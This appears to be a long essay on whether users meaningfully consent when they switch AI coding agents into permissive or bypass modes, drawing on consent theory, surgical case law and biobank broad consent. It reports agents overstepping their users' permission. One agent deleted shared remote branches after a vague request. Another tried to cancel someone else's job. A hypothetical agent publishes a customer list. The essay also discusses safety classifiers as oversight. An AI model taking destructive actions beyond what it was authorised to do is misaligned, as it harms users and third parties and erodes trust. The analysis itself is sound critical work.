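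But Steinberg doesn't claim that ignorance always defeats consent, because people seem able to consent in some settings despite radical ignorance. Exploratory surgery is a plausible example, since neither the patient nor the surgeon can know what the surgeon will decide to do until he has looked. Steinberg explains that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed under certain institutional conditions that protect the person's autonomy. For surgery, those might include the surgeon's training, the hospital's rules and a regulator who can stop him from practising.

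If Steinberg is right, whether the user's choice counts as consent depends both on how much she knew and on what protects her from what she didn't know. In bypass mode, her only protection is what she has set up herself, such as a container or a backup. Auto mode adds a classifier to check the agent, but the vendor that supplies the classifier also wants her to use the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent tends to grow when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and works unsupervised. A classifier with no outside supervision is therefore a weaker substitute for the user's knowledge than a medical regulator is for a patient's, even if the classifier works well.

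### When a burdensome alternative undermines consent

Suppose the owner does understand the risks, but turned on auto mode after answering sixty prompts in one afternoon. She might say afterwards that she had no real choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat coercion as a kind of threat, in which refusing would leave a person much worse off than she was before or ought to be. The prompts don't meet this definition, because a user who refuses auto mode can still use the agent, though it works more slowly, or do the job by hand.

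Lacking a decent alternative is not enough to make consent involuntary, though some philosophers make the broader claim that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia tests that claim with two patients. A poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. A rich woman can afford the drug she needs to survive, but it has very unpleasant side effects. If the lack of a decent alternative made his consent involuntary, it would make hers involuntary too, and her doctor could not ethically give her the drug, which is absurd.

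Miller and Wertheimer suggest a narrower test, under which consent fails when the offer itself unfairly reduces the person's options. A robber who demands "your money or your life" has taken away the option of keeping both. The rich patient's alternatives are bad because of her disease, and the doctor has taken none of them away.

The vendor may be partly responsible for making the user's alternative bad. Inspecting every change takes time under any design, but the vendor decides how many prompts to show and how to group them. If a vendor showed forty prompts where one would have done, and offered a permissive mode in the fortieth, it would have made refusal more burdensome and then offered relief from that burden. That would count against the consent, and more so if the vendor could easily have provided a way for the user to stay in control with fewer interruptions.

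Anthropic has built ways to reduce the prompts, which doesn't suggest it was trying to wear users down. But before auto mode, users who were tired of prompts had few good alternatives, so those who chose bypass mode then could more plausibly say they were pressured into it than those who choose it now.

Employees have a stronger case than independent users. If a manager sets deadlines that nobody can meet while stopping for approval prompts, an employee who refuses the permissive mode risks their job, and the employer has created that risk. Solove reports that European data-protection guidance treats consent as invalid when refusing has negative consequences, and so rarely accepts an employee's consent to an employer's demands for data. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, adds that European law recognizes abuse of dependency as a form of duress, and that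 such dependency could arise where people effectively need an AI assistant to use a service.

An independent user worn down by prompts has a different complaint, which is that she had decent alternatives but was too tired to consider them. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, applies the theory of consent to software agents and lists attention separately from free will among the criteria for valid consent. The distinction matters because a user who lacks freedom needs a better alternative, while a tired user may only need the vendor to ask about the mode at the start of a session, when she is fresh. Claude Code's "Yes, and switch to auto mode" option instead offers the change while she is trying to get past a prompt.

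### Void consent and weak consent

Critics often fail to distinguish between two conclusions. One is that the user's consent is void, so the agent acted without any permission. The other is that her consent is weak, so it permits something but isn't enough on its own to justify what the agent did, and she needs other protection as well.

Epstein (2006), in *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation*, recalls a long-standing complaint that consents which satisfied courts and institutions often failed to reflect autonomous decisions. If only an autonomous authorization counts as consent, consent to a permissive mode is void. Singh's criteria lead to a similar result because they require the person's beliefs to be "true and complete", a standard that, read strictly, no user of a permissive mode could meet.

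But if the owner's consent was void, the agent had no more permission to reformat her files than to publish the customer list, even though she asked for the reformatting and was pleased with it. On the same view, Vonk could not have accepted the risk of a mishap, however carefully he thought about it. Solove objects to this kind of result in privacy law, arguing that people would rarely be free to make their own decisions if the law overrode consent whenever it had flaws.

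Solove's alternative is "murky consent", a middle category between full consent and none. It gives an organization only a limited licence, which a regulator or court can find invalid, and the organization takes on four duties in return. Solove restricts his argument to privacy, so the table's right-hand column extends these duties to a setting he does not discuss.

| Solove's duty | What it requires | A possible equivalent for permissive modes |
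|---|---|---|
| Obtain consent appropriately | Stronger methods as the risk rises, and no trickery | A notice for light editing, but a slower and more deliberate step before bypass mode on a laptop full of client files |
| Avoid thwarting reasonable expectations | No use of the consent for things people would not reasonably expect | No publishing of a customer list because it sits in the website's folder |
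| Loyalty | The person's interests come before the organization's | No choosing a default because it increases usage |
| Avoid unreasonable risk | No risk out of proportion to the benefit | No deleting the only copy of a file to make a folder tidier |

Weak consent means that the website's owner authorized the reformatting and accepted some risk of mistakes. But her choice of auto mode does not settle who was at fault for what happened to the customer list, because the vendor also had duties.

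Much of the writing that seems to argue that consent is void comes closer to arguing that it is limited. *From Chat to Agent* (2026) calls consent "structurally broken" across products built on language models, but it proposes, among other remedies, permission limited to a particular task, which is still a form of consent. O'Neill's *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) concludes that informed consent provides some, but limited, justification.

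Others doubt that better consent procedures could ever be enough. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) find a loss of faith in consent across American law, from digital contracts to criminal punishment, yet they regard consent as indispensable to a liberal legal order. They argue that reforming the rules of consent will typically fail to protect vulnerable people unless the surrounding conditions change too. Medicine already relies on more than consent. Hospitals, for example, sterilize instruments without asking each patient. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that many medical decisions do not rest on patient autonomy and are justified by values such as beneficence and justice.

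The main drawback of weak consent is uncertainty. Solove wants organizations that rely on murky consent to feel uneasy, and he expects regulators to work out the limits case by case. A vendor that can never be sure a user's choice will count as consent may protect itself by bringing back approval prompts, which would leave a careful, well-informed user worse off. This is a real drawback, but treating her choice as if she had never made it would be worse.

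### Hiring a builder

Critics also have to account for everyday consent, because very little of it would be valid if ignorance of the details made consent void. A homeowner who hires a builder has no list of everything the builder will cut, drill or throw away, and someone who lends a friend her car doesn't ask for the route. The legal scholar Brian Bix, whom Solove quotes, goes further and says that consent is missing from most of the contracts people now make. He still thinks courts should enforce them, because too many challenges would make commerce unpredictable.

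This argument succeeds against the claim that consent to a permissive mode is void. It is much less effective against the claim that such consent is weak, because everyday permissions have supports that permissions given to an agent often lack.

O'Neill thinks everyday transactions such as shopping, buying train tickets and taking clothes to the cleaners are acceptable only if everyone takes part willingly and knows their essential features, and people usually do. Lending a friend a car also passes this test. The IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) lists it as an example of consent to "a clearly defined action". The friend will drive the car and bring it back, the ways this can go wrong are familiar, and the car key does not open the house. But an agent running on a laptop with the owner's logins may be able to reach her files, the shared repository and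 the live site, and a single change of mode can remove the approval prompts for all of them.

Hiring a builder is closer to using an agent, because a builder also makes decisions that nobody listed beforehand. Steinberg's account helps explain why the homeowner's consent still counts. The homeowner relies on building codes, inspections, insurance and courts to make up for what she doesn't know. The builder also has his own money and reputation at stake, while an agent has neither. As Rida notes, an agent has no legal personality and cannot be a defendant, so any claim has to be brought against a person or a company.

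Builders and agents also differ in two practical ways. A homeowner can hear a builder start on the wrong wall and stop him before it comes down, but an agent may finish a deletion before its user notices. And a builder who finds old letters behind the plaster will probably ring the homeowner before throwing them away, even though the contract doesn't mention letters, because he knows what people tend to care about in a house. An agent may also notice something odd and ask, but its user has less experience to help predict when it will.

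Defenders may prefer to compare the agent to a new assistant, who also gets broad access and decides how to do the work. An employer can check the assistant's references and increase her responsibilities gradually, and experienced users of Claude Code seem to build trust in much the same way. But a month later, the employer is still working with the person she tested. A vendor can replace the model or change what a mode does in an update, and some of the user's experience is then with a product she no longer has.

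An agent is sometimes safer than a builder because its work is easier to undo. A developer working in a container with every version of her files saved can reverse almost anything the agent does there, while a homeowner can't get a demolished wall back. The developer needs to know very little about the agent's next step, and her consent is at least as good as the homeowner's. The website's owner, however, had her customers' addresses in the project folder, and in auto mode the only safeguard against the agent publishing them on the live site was a second model from the same vendor.

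## The case that the consent is real but limited in scope

A user can validly consent and still have a complaint about what the agent did, because she may have consented to something else. People who hold this middle position accept that choosing a permissive mode is a real choice with effects, but they think disputes after a loss are usually about the scope of the consent, meaning the set of actions it makes permissible.

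In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and it often exists both as a local copy on the developer's machine and as a remote copy on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. Anthropic designed auto mode to block a command like this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only her local branches. Suppose instead that she had deliberately chosen bypass mode, so the deletion went through.

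### Permission not to ask and permission to act

A permissive mode changes when the agent has to check with the user. She can allow the agent to act without checking and still not permit everything it does. An employer might tell a new assistant, "Don't ring me about office supplies, just order them." The assistant can then order paper without asking, but the instruction would not excuse him for ordering a piano.

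Some settings already spare the user the prompts without letting the agent do more, such as Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode and the pairing of `never` with `read-only` in Codex. Conversely, a user in Manual mode who types "delete the branch called `test-2`" has plainly permitted the deletion, but the agent still has to ask before running the command.

In the branches example, bypass mode gave the agent permission not to ask, but permission to delete the remote branches had to come from the request or something else in the session. The word "Everything" in Anthropic's description of bypass mode does not grant that permission, because it refers only to which commands run without a prompt.

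The mode has some bearing on what the user permitted. By turning off the prompts, she has shown that she prefers a few small mistakes to constant interruptions, so the agent can reasonably settle small doubts itself, such as what to call a new file. That doesn't mean she wants it to settle every doubt itself, however much is at stake.

### What fixes the scope

*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) asks which principle determines the range of actions that someone permits by giving consent. In a review of the book, Woodard imagines an owner who agrees to let a friend stay at her summer home. May the friend also bring a partner, or a dog? The answer could depend on what the owner intended, what she communicated, or what the evidence makes it reasonable to infer. Philosophers developed these accounts for dealings between two people, so here the agent stands in for whoever is accountable for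 its actions.

If the consenter's intention fixes the scope of her consent, an action falls within it only when she intends to release the other person from a duty not to do it. This account is attractive because it lets the consenter decide what she consents to, and deciding whether to consent has little value without that control. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) holds that consent is an attitude, which can exist even if she never communicates it. On this account, the deletion was within the scope if the user meant to include the remote branches, but not if she had only her local ones in mind.

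She may not have thought about the server at all, but her intention can still have limits, because people can decide what they permit without picturing each case. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter of Dougherty's book, treats permissive intentions as dividing possible interactions into two sets. A user who thinks "my old stuff, nobody else's" has made such a division, even if she hasn't thought of any particular branch.

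Manson's essay *The Scope of Consent* explains which details a person must have in mind when consenting. A patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't know that the syringe comes from Scotland, so she can't have intended to permit the use of a Scottish syringe. Yet the clinician doesn't wrong her by using one, because nobody needs permission to use Scottish goods. Puncturing her skin does need permission, so her consent covers that only if she intended to permit it. Similarly, the user needn't have thought about the order in which the agent would delete her branches. But destroying work on a shared server needs permission, and if she never thought of it, she probably didn't permit it.

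On the communication account, an action is within the scope of consent when the consenter intends to permit it and the other person recognises that she does. The argument for this account is that she doesn't really control his behaviour unless he acts because she consented. If the user meant to permit deleting the remote branches too, but the agent interpreted her as permitting only the deletion of local ones, deleting the remote ones was outside the scope.

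Dougherty rejects both accounts, partly because people make mistakes about what they are permitting. In Woodard's example, the owner of the summer home says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that her friend has a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. The friend may still bring it, even if the owner privately didn't want a Labrador in the house. Similarly, a user who gives the agent a written list of branches to delete has authorized it to delete all of them, including one she had forgotten was on it.

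Dougherty's own account bases the scope of consent on evidence. Under his Due Diligence Principle, consent covers an action at a given time if the person who gave it has not changed her mind and the evidence then available sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant it to cover the action. The evidence the other person would have after making the inquiries he ought to make must also support that interpretation. Evidence counts only if both people must reasonably accept that it is relevant, and the amount needed depends partly on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

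The agent can judge what the user meant from the request, the user's earlier messages, the project's written instructions and the way developers ordinarily use the phrase. It can also easily check Git, the program that keeps track of the branches, to see which ones developers have already merged into the main code and who last changed each one. A merged branch that the user created a year ago probably counts as an "old branch", but one that a colleague changed last Tuesday does not. A single delete command can therefore be only partly within the scope of the user's consent.

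The table compares the accounts on four versions of the story. It assumes that all the remote branches belong to the user.

| What happened | Intention | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She meant only the local copies, and nothing in the session suggested otherwise | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| She meant the remote copies too, and the agent guessed this from thin evidence | Inside | Arguably inside | Outside |
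| She meant the remote copies too, but never said so. The agent thought she meant the local ones and ran the wrong command | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| She meant only the local copies, but had just complained about old branches cluttering the server | Outside | Outside | Probably inside |

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, would dispute the evidence account's verdict on the lucky guess. In Ichikawa's example, you ask to have some friends over in my back yard, and a passing train drowns out my answer, which is yes. On Dougherty's principle, my consent doesn't cover the visit, because your evidence leaves open whether I said yes. Ichikawa thinks my consent does cover the visit, but that you have a separate duty to check. If you skip the check, you are careless with my property rights but don't violate them.

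Ichikawa's description seems right for the lucky guess. A user who wanted the remote branches gone would be unlikely to say the agent had no permission to delete them, though she might say it took a chance. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because on either view the agent should have looked before deleting anything.

The evidence account works better for the user who complained about the server. She gave the agent good reason to think she meant the remote branches, so it would be unfair to blame the agent for violating a restriction she hadn't mentioned. Manson thinks people with unusual restrictions ought to make them known, and reports that on one view of consent, a clinician does not wrong a patient by ignoring a restriction the patient could easily have mentioned. Users therefore have some responsibility for the scope of their consent. For example, a developer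 who keeps old branches as an archive should write this down where the agent will read it.

### Two operations

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in surgery. The stricter rule comes from *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota case in which Justice Brown considered what a patient's consent to surgery on one ear allowed her surgeon to do.

Mohr consulted Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, about her right ear. He found a large perforation in the eardrum and a polyp behind it, and he recommended an operation. She agreed after talking to her family doctor. Williams had also looked at her left ear but couldn't see enough to diagnose it fully, and Mohr went into hospital believing that nothing was wrong with it. Once she was unconscious, he examined the left ear thoroughly and found it worse than the right, with diseased and dead bone. Her family doctor, who was there at her request,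 confirmed the finding and made no objection. Williams then operated on the left ear instead of the right. Mohr sued for assault and battery, claiming that the operation had greatly damaged her hearing.

The jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his order while refusing to end the case in the surgeon's favour. Brown accepted that Williams had operated skilfully, but compared a patient's consent to a contract, which authorizes the physician to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". If Williams had gone beyond that consent, he had acted unlawfully even without negligence or bad intent, though his good faith and the benefit of the operation could affect the damages.

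Brown made exceptions for emergencies and for unexpected conditions that a surgeon discovers during an authorized operation and that would endanger the patient's life or health if left untreated. Williams had discovered the trouble in Mohr's left ear through a separate examination, and a jury had to decide how urgent it was. When the case returned to the court, Lewis (1906), in *Mohr v. Williams*, summarized the earlier ruling that the evidence had not conclusively shown Mohr agreed, expressly or by implication, to the operation on that ear.

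Half a century later, the North Carolina Supreme Court gave surgeons more freedom in *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956). Parrott, a surgeon, diagnosed appendicitis, and Kennedy agreed to an operation. After making the incision, he found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them because he thought they could become dangerous. Kennedy then developed phlebitis, an inflammation of a vein, in her leg. She testified that Parrott had told her he cut a blood vessel while puncturing a cyst, which he denied. Five medical experts testified that the phlebitis came from the anaesthetic, the operation and the time in bed. The trial judge dismissed her case without sending it to the jury, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

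Chief Justice Barnhill explained that the stricter rule dated from a time when patients were normally awake during surgery and could answer a question. An anaesthetized patient can't answer, and a surgeon often can't complete the diagnosis until after the incision. Barnhill concluded that courts should treat consent to a major internal operation as general unless there is proof to the contrary. The surgeon may then treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision if his sound professional judgment requires it. The rule applies only when the patient can't consent at the time and nobody with authority to consent for her is immediately available.

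In *Mohr*, the patient consented to surgery on one ear and the surgeon operated on the other. The case supports a user who asked the agent to clean up "my local branches" and lost the remote ones. The request in Anthropic's example didn't specify local or remote branches, so a defender of the agent might cite *Kennedy* and treat the request as general consent to remove whatever old branches the agent found. But the reasons for the rule in *Kennedy* are mostly missing here. The user is probably at her keyboard, or will be back by morning. Parrott's alternative was to close the incision, wait for Kennedy to recover, and tell her that she had cysts that might cause serious trouble, whereas the agent could have left the old branches alone with almost no harm.

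*Kennedy* is a better precedent for an agent that is moving an online shop's database overnight and discovers a fault that will keep the shop offline until someone repairs it. If the owner is asleep, repairing the fault is much like puncturing the cysts, but deleting unrelated records that the agent came across is not.

In *Mohr*, the patient had asked her family doctor to attend because she was nervous about the anaesthetic, and the court found no evidence that she had authorized him to agree to a different operation. Likewise, a user who turns on a reviewer mode wants a second model to check the agent, but she hasn't necessarily asked it to agree to new things for her. This reading fits Anthropic's instructions to its classifier, under which anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. So when the classifier allows an action, it is judging, correctly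 or not, that she has already permitted it.

Consent to the use of property may follow different norms from consent to the use of the body, as Sun argues in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (2025), but it has limits too. A friend who borrows a car for the weekend and keeps it for a month has gone beyond what the owner allowed.

### Whose consent is needed

On a shared server, some branches will belong to other people. Manson points out that a person's consent typically releases others only from obligations they owe to her. Parents can consent to treatment for their own children but not for anyone else's. If the user tells the agent to delete every branch, including her colleague's, her intent is clear, but she can't waive her colleague's claim to his work.

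A developer who looks after a team's shared repository may have authority over her colleagues' branches that comes with her role. Manson contrasts individual consent, which someone can give on a whim, with an official's permission for a new building. The official's power comes with the job and must be used according to the planning rules. Similarly, if the team has agreed to remove branches 90 days after merging them, the developer can have the agent remove her colleagues' branches on that basis. Her login will probably let the agent delete all the other branches too, but that access doesn't give her the right to have them deleted.

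Agents can also confuse one person's property with another's. In another example from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing-cluster job with the closest matching name. If that job belonged to someone else, even an explicit instruction from the user would not have authorized the deletion.

Singh argues that an agent helping a user, Alice, post a photograph of herself with her friends needs the friends' consent as well as hers. Singh adds that, ideally, anyone whom an action might harm should consent to it. Taken literally, this is too demanding, since a shop's agent would need rival shops' consent to cut a price. On Manson's narrower approach, consent to an act matters only where some norm, usually a right, forbids the act without it. An ordinary business email may annoy the recipient without violating her rights. But if the agent attaches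 another customer's order history, that customer has a claim that neither the sender nor the recipient can waive. The same is true of the customers whose addresses ended up on the website.

When an employer sets the mode for its staff, an employee doesn't consent to anything merely by running the agent in that mode. This doesn't always matter, because the company can accept risks to its own code, but neither the company nor the employee can accept every risk on the other's behalf.

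| What the agent does | If the employer set the mode | If the employee chose the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the company's code | The employer can accept this risk | She can accept it only as far as her job allows |
| Deletes the employee's own photos from the laptop | The employer cannot accept this risk for her | She can accept it |
| Sends a customer's data to a stranger | The employer cannot accept this risk for the customer | She cannot accept it either |

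Even where the table allows someone to accept a risk, their choice of mode may not show that they did. An employer that turned on auto mode to save its developers time may not have considered that the agent could delete its code. Agency law treats a similar question about the employee as one of actual authority, which matters when someone has to pay for the loss.

### Whether the agent can follow such a limit

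The most serious objection is that these limits are useless to an agent that has to act now. Woodard complains that Dougherty's principle is extremely demanding, since applying it means weighing conventions, context, history, personality and how hard it would be to find out more. People in real disputes lack the full facts that philosophers have when they test the principle on invented cases. If someone can always decide afterwards that the user had not permitted a particular act, the agent's only safe policy is to ask about everything, which defeats the user's purpose in choosing a permissive mode to avoid questions.

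*Consent and Disagreement* (Bagchi, 2024) suggests that such disputes are to be expected, because people who give consent and people who receive it know different facts and so rely on different ideas of consent. In November 2019, Christopher Martorella agreed to buy a property under a contract that did not depend on financing. The pandemic delayed his wife's mortgage application, and she was hospitalized with COVID-19 before the sale closed. He couldn't complete the purchase on time and lost more than $180,000. Martorella had not understood his promise as unconditional, but the seller had, and the court agreed with the seller. Similarly, after the agent deletes the branches, the user will remember what she meant, but the vendor will have only the words she typed.

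Ichikawa's statement of Dougherty's principle partly answers this, because it makes the scope of consent depend on the evidence at the time of the action rather than on the outcome. Even if the remote branches turn out to be worthless, the agent had too little evidence to delete them. The agent can therefore apply the same standard before it acts. Singh wants research on agents to take this prospective view, because the literature on consent mostly examines violations after the fact, as a court does. *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, an earlier paper by Dougherty on sexual ethics, defends a duty of this kind, to take adequate steps to find out whether a partner is willing.

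The objection also overlooks a third option for an agent in doubt, besides acting and asking, which is to do the part of the job that the request clearly covers and leave the rest. The agent could delete the user's merged local branches, leave the server alone, and end its report with a list of remote branches that look old. She would see no prompt, and she could have those branches deleted too by sending one more message. Her permission not to ask therefore affects how the agent should handle a doubt, but it does not mean the agent should resolve the doubt by acting.

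This suggests that when a broad reading of the request would destroy or disclose something, and a narrow reading would leave that option open, the agent should follow the narrow one. This rule doesn't help when holding back would also cause harm, as with the shop's database, or when the agent doesn't notice any doubt, for example because it mistakes a shared branch for its own. But it would have saved the remote branches, and the agent can apply it without working out exactly what the user had in mind.

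Some uncertainty remains, and surgeons have a better way to deal with it. Parrott's experts could testify that puncturing enlarged cysts was accepted practice and that they would have done the same. Coding agents are too new to have a settled practice, and "clean up" may mean different things in a two-person start-up and a bank. Bagchi recommends that contract law respond to disagreements about consent with rules suited to the context and, in some cases, apply them flexibly. Anthropic's default blocks are an early attempt at such rules for agents. But if a vendor defended a deletion by saying that its list of blocks did not forbid it, a user who had never seen the list could fairly reply that it was no evidence of what she meant.

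## The case for broad consent with continuing oversight, on the model of medicine

Suppose the vendor had first described its list of blocks, who applies the list, and how to withdraw, and the user had agreed to all of that. Some ethicists would say that her standing approval could be valid even though she didn't know which actions it would cover. She would have to understand the system that oversees the agent, and that system would have to work as the vendor described.

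Medical researchers developed this kind of consent for biobanks, which are collections of blood, tissue and health data that scientists draw on for decades.

### How biobanks came to broad consent

Someone who gives blood to a biobank today cannot know what researchers will want to test it for in twenty years. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, point out that biobanks can now share samples with researchers around the world, and that the possible uses are too many and too unpredictable to list in advance. Asking every donor for consent to every new study is expensive, and sometimes impossible because donors have died or gave their samples anonymously.

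Ethicists have proposed several kinds of consent in response. The table sets four of them beside the approval mode that each most resembles.

| Kind of consent | What the donor learns | Who decides about later studies | Nearest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | The details of one study | The donor, because a new study needs a new consent | Approval of one named action |
| Broad | The kinds of research, the limits and the system of oversight | An ethics committee, within the limits | Reviewer mode |
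| Blanket | That researchers may use the sample for anything | The researchers | Bypass mode |
| Dynamic | The details of each new study as it comes up, usually online | The donor, case by case | Per-action approval |

Broad and blanket consent may seem almost the same to a donor when she signs, because either way she signs once and hears about no particular study. The difference is that broad consent requires oversight afterwards. *‘It is an entrustment’*, which examines biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, defines broad consent as permission for future research of any kind "with appropriate governance processes in place". If nobody runs those processes, the donor has in effect given blanket consent, whatever the form calls it. Similarly, a user who chose a reviewer mode would in effect have given blanket consent if the reviewer approved everything.

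Dynamic consent gives donors the most control but also requires the most effort from them. It still requires far less than per-action approval. A user with 120 prompts a day answers as many in one day as a donor who received one request a month would answer in ten years.

### What the American rules require

The Common Rule, the set of US federal regulations on research with human subjects, formally recognized broad consent in a revision that took effect in January 2019. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) allows researchers to use broad consent only to store, maintain and later study identifiable information and samples. A patient can't use it to agree in advance to whatever drug trials her hospital might run.

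Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Elements of Broad Consent* and *Understanding Broad Consent* explain what the consent form must cover. The main elements are:

- the foreseeable risks and the likely benefits
- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential
- the donor's freedom to refuse, or to stop later, without penalty
- the kinds of research that may follow, in enough detail for a reasonable person to decide
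- which information or samples researchers may use, whether they may share them, and with what kinds of institution
- how long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely
- a warning, unless researchers will give the donor details of each study, that she won't hear about them and might have refused some

The form must also explain whether donors will receive medically important results, and whom to contact with questions or after an injury. No ethics board can waive any of these elements.

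The most useful warning to borrow is that the donor might have refused some studies. When a user turns on a permissive mode, the vendor could show an equivalent: "The agent will not tell you about each action before it takes it. You might have refused some of them."

*Understanding Broad Consent* accepts that a consent form cannot name every type of research but advises naming sensitive ones, such as work with embryonic stem cells. Similarly, a description of a permissive mode could name deletions, payments and outgoing messages without mentioning actions like reformatting files.

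The rule also requires an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, to carry out what the regulations call a limited review after the donor has signed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the board must confirm that researchers obtained broad consent, that the consent covers the new study, and that privacy protections are adequate. Anthropic's classifier performs a similar check when it compares an action with what the user asked for.

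Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule* explains that, under the rule, once someone has declined to give broad consent, a board cannot waive consent for that use. Applied to agents, this would mean that if a user rejects a deploy at a prompt and then switches to auto mode, the classifier should treat her refusal as still in force.

Broad consent takes work to administer, and some institutions have decided against it. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* explains that the university's review board does not plan to offer the option, because investigators would need a sophisticated tracking system and the regulations allow other routes, such as removing identifiers. One university's decision is weak evidence of how common broad consent is. But an institution that promises to respect the limits people set has to keep a record of those limits,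 and so would an agent's vendor.

### The dispute over whether it is consent at all

The best-known defence of broad consent came from a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health. *Broad Consent For Research With Biological Samples* (Grady, Eckstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that donors give broad consent at the start, that an oversight body check later studies, and that donors receive information during the research where feasible.

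Zeiger (2015), in *Workshop on the use of biospecimens calls for broad initial consent*, summarizes the workshop group's five reasons for asking donors for consent. Consent shows respect for donors, lets them control whether researchers use their samples, lets them judge whether the risks and burdens are acceptable, lets them decide whether to contribute to the goals of research, and supports transparency and public trust. Only judging the risks and burdens seems to require details of each study, and donors can judge these in general terms if the oversight body screens out studies that would change the risks and burdens.

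The group also cites surveys of more than 100,000 people around the world. Most respondents wanted a say in whether researchers used their tissue but cared less about which study it went to. They made exceptions for some controversial research, such as cloning, and some commercial research. Grady and colleagues suggest building such exceptions into the consent. A vendor could do the same by asking users which actions they would never want an agent to take without approval.

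More recent evidence shows a similar preference. In the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Patients support a broader use of their biological material and health data*, patient representatives strongly supported letting donors agree to any health research that an ethics committee approves. These representatives deal with hospitals regularly, though, and may trust ethics committees more than most people do. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* also cites research suggesting that donors' preferences when they first consent don't reliably predict their later opinions. This is a reason to keep donors informed and let them withdraw, as Grady and colleagues recommend.

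Supporters of dynamic consent think donors should make the later decisions themselves. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, examine six arguments for that view and conclude that broad consent is still the better choice for large biobanks. According to the Ethics Blog's (2013) discussion of their article, dynamic consent would have hundreds of thousands of people spend the rest of their lives reading about studies of samples they gave decades ago, while researchers could come and go as they pleased. The blog calls these donors "ethical gate-keepers", a term that also fairly describes a user in Manual mode.

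Some defenders go further and argue that researchers and the bodies that govern them should make the decisions about biobank research, because the research is a collective project. That argument doesn't apply to agents, because the website's owner is running her own business and no public project gives the vendor a claim to decide what happens to her files.

Mats Hansson, who later co-authored the NIH workshop paper, argued with colleagues in an influential article that broad consent is acceptable if the biobank handles information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies. The Norwegian medical ethicist Bjørn Hofmann replies in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?* (2009) that these conditions are either so strict that hardly any biobank could meet them or so loose that they protect nobody.

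Safe handling is hard to promise because nobody knows what a sample will reveal in future, or to whom. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh, investigators identified her killer through a biobank whose samples had been taken to diagnose a metabolic disorder. Donors have a real opportunity to withdraw only if the biobank tells them enough about each study to decide whether to leave, but a biobank that does this has gone back to asking for informed consent.

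Ethics boards also make mistakes. A Norwegian project that began in 2001 tested newborns for genes linked to type 1 diabetes, told the parents the results, and planned to follow the children with those genes for fifteen years. The regional ethics committee approved it and did not find its handling of information controversial, although the researchers did. After parents raised concerns, it emerged that the project breached Norwegian rules on genetic testing.

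Hofmann also objects to stretching a narrow consent. Hansson and colleagues would let researchers use samples donated for cancer research in other kinds of research, because the donors hadn't refused. Hofmann asks whether agreeing to give £900 to cancer research means agreeing to give £9,000. Similarly, a user who approves one shell command has approved very little.

Hofmann (2024), in *From consent to authorization*, argues that people can authorize biobank research with limited knowledge, under conditions such as outside assessment and a right to withdraw, as long as nobody calls this consent. He considers "authorization" the more honest word because it doesn't imply that the donor understood what would happen. The authorization would have to specify who is responsible for breaches, how the biobank will compensate people for them, and how far withdrawal is possible.

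The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, since both accept that a donor can permit studies she knows little about if someone else checks them and she can leave. They disagree about whether that counts as consent and about how well the checks work. The second disagreement matters more for the owner of the website, because calling her choice an authorization would be more honest of the vendor but would not have kept the customer list off the live site.

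### Decisions that arise when nobody can answer

Broad consent leaves later decisions to a committee. Someone who starts an agent before going to bed needs a way to guide the decisions that come up while she sleeps. Medicine has long dealt with this problem in patients who lose the capacity to decide, and its main tool is advance consent, or advance refusal, given while the patient is still competent.

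A living will states which treatments a patient would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) notes that a 1990 US law required patients to be told they could record their preferences this way.

Angela Fagerlin, a psychologist, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, argued in *Enough* (2004) that living wills had failed. For a living will to work, people have to write one, know what they would want in circumstances they have never faced, and state it clearly. The document then has to reach whoever makes the decision, and that person has to understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider thought living wills failed at each step and that better forms would not solve the problem. They preferred a simpler document in which the patient names someone to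 decide for her.

Written instructions to an agent can fail at the same points. The owner may write none. If she writes "don't touch anything important", she leaves the hard part, deciding what is important, to the agent. In a long session, an early instruction can drop out of the text the model is working from. But unlike most patients with a living will, the owner can see how her instructions worked and then revise them. For example, she can run an agent overnight on Monday, read the results on Tuesday and correct her instructions.

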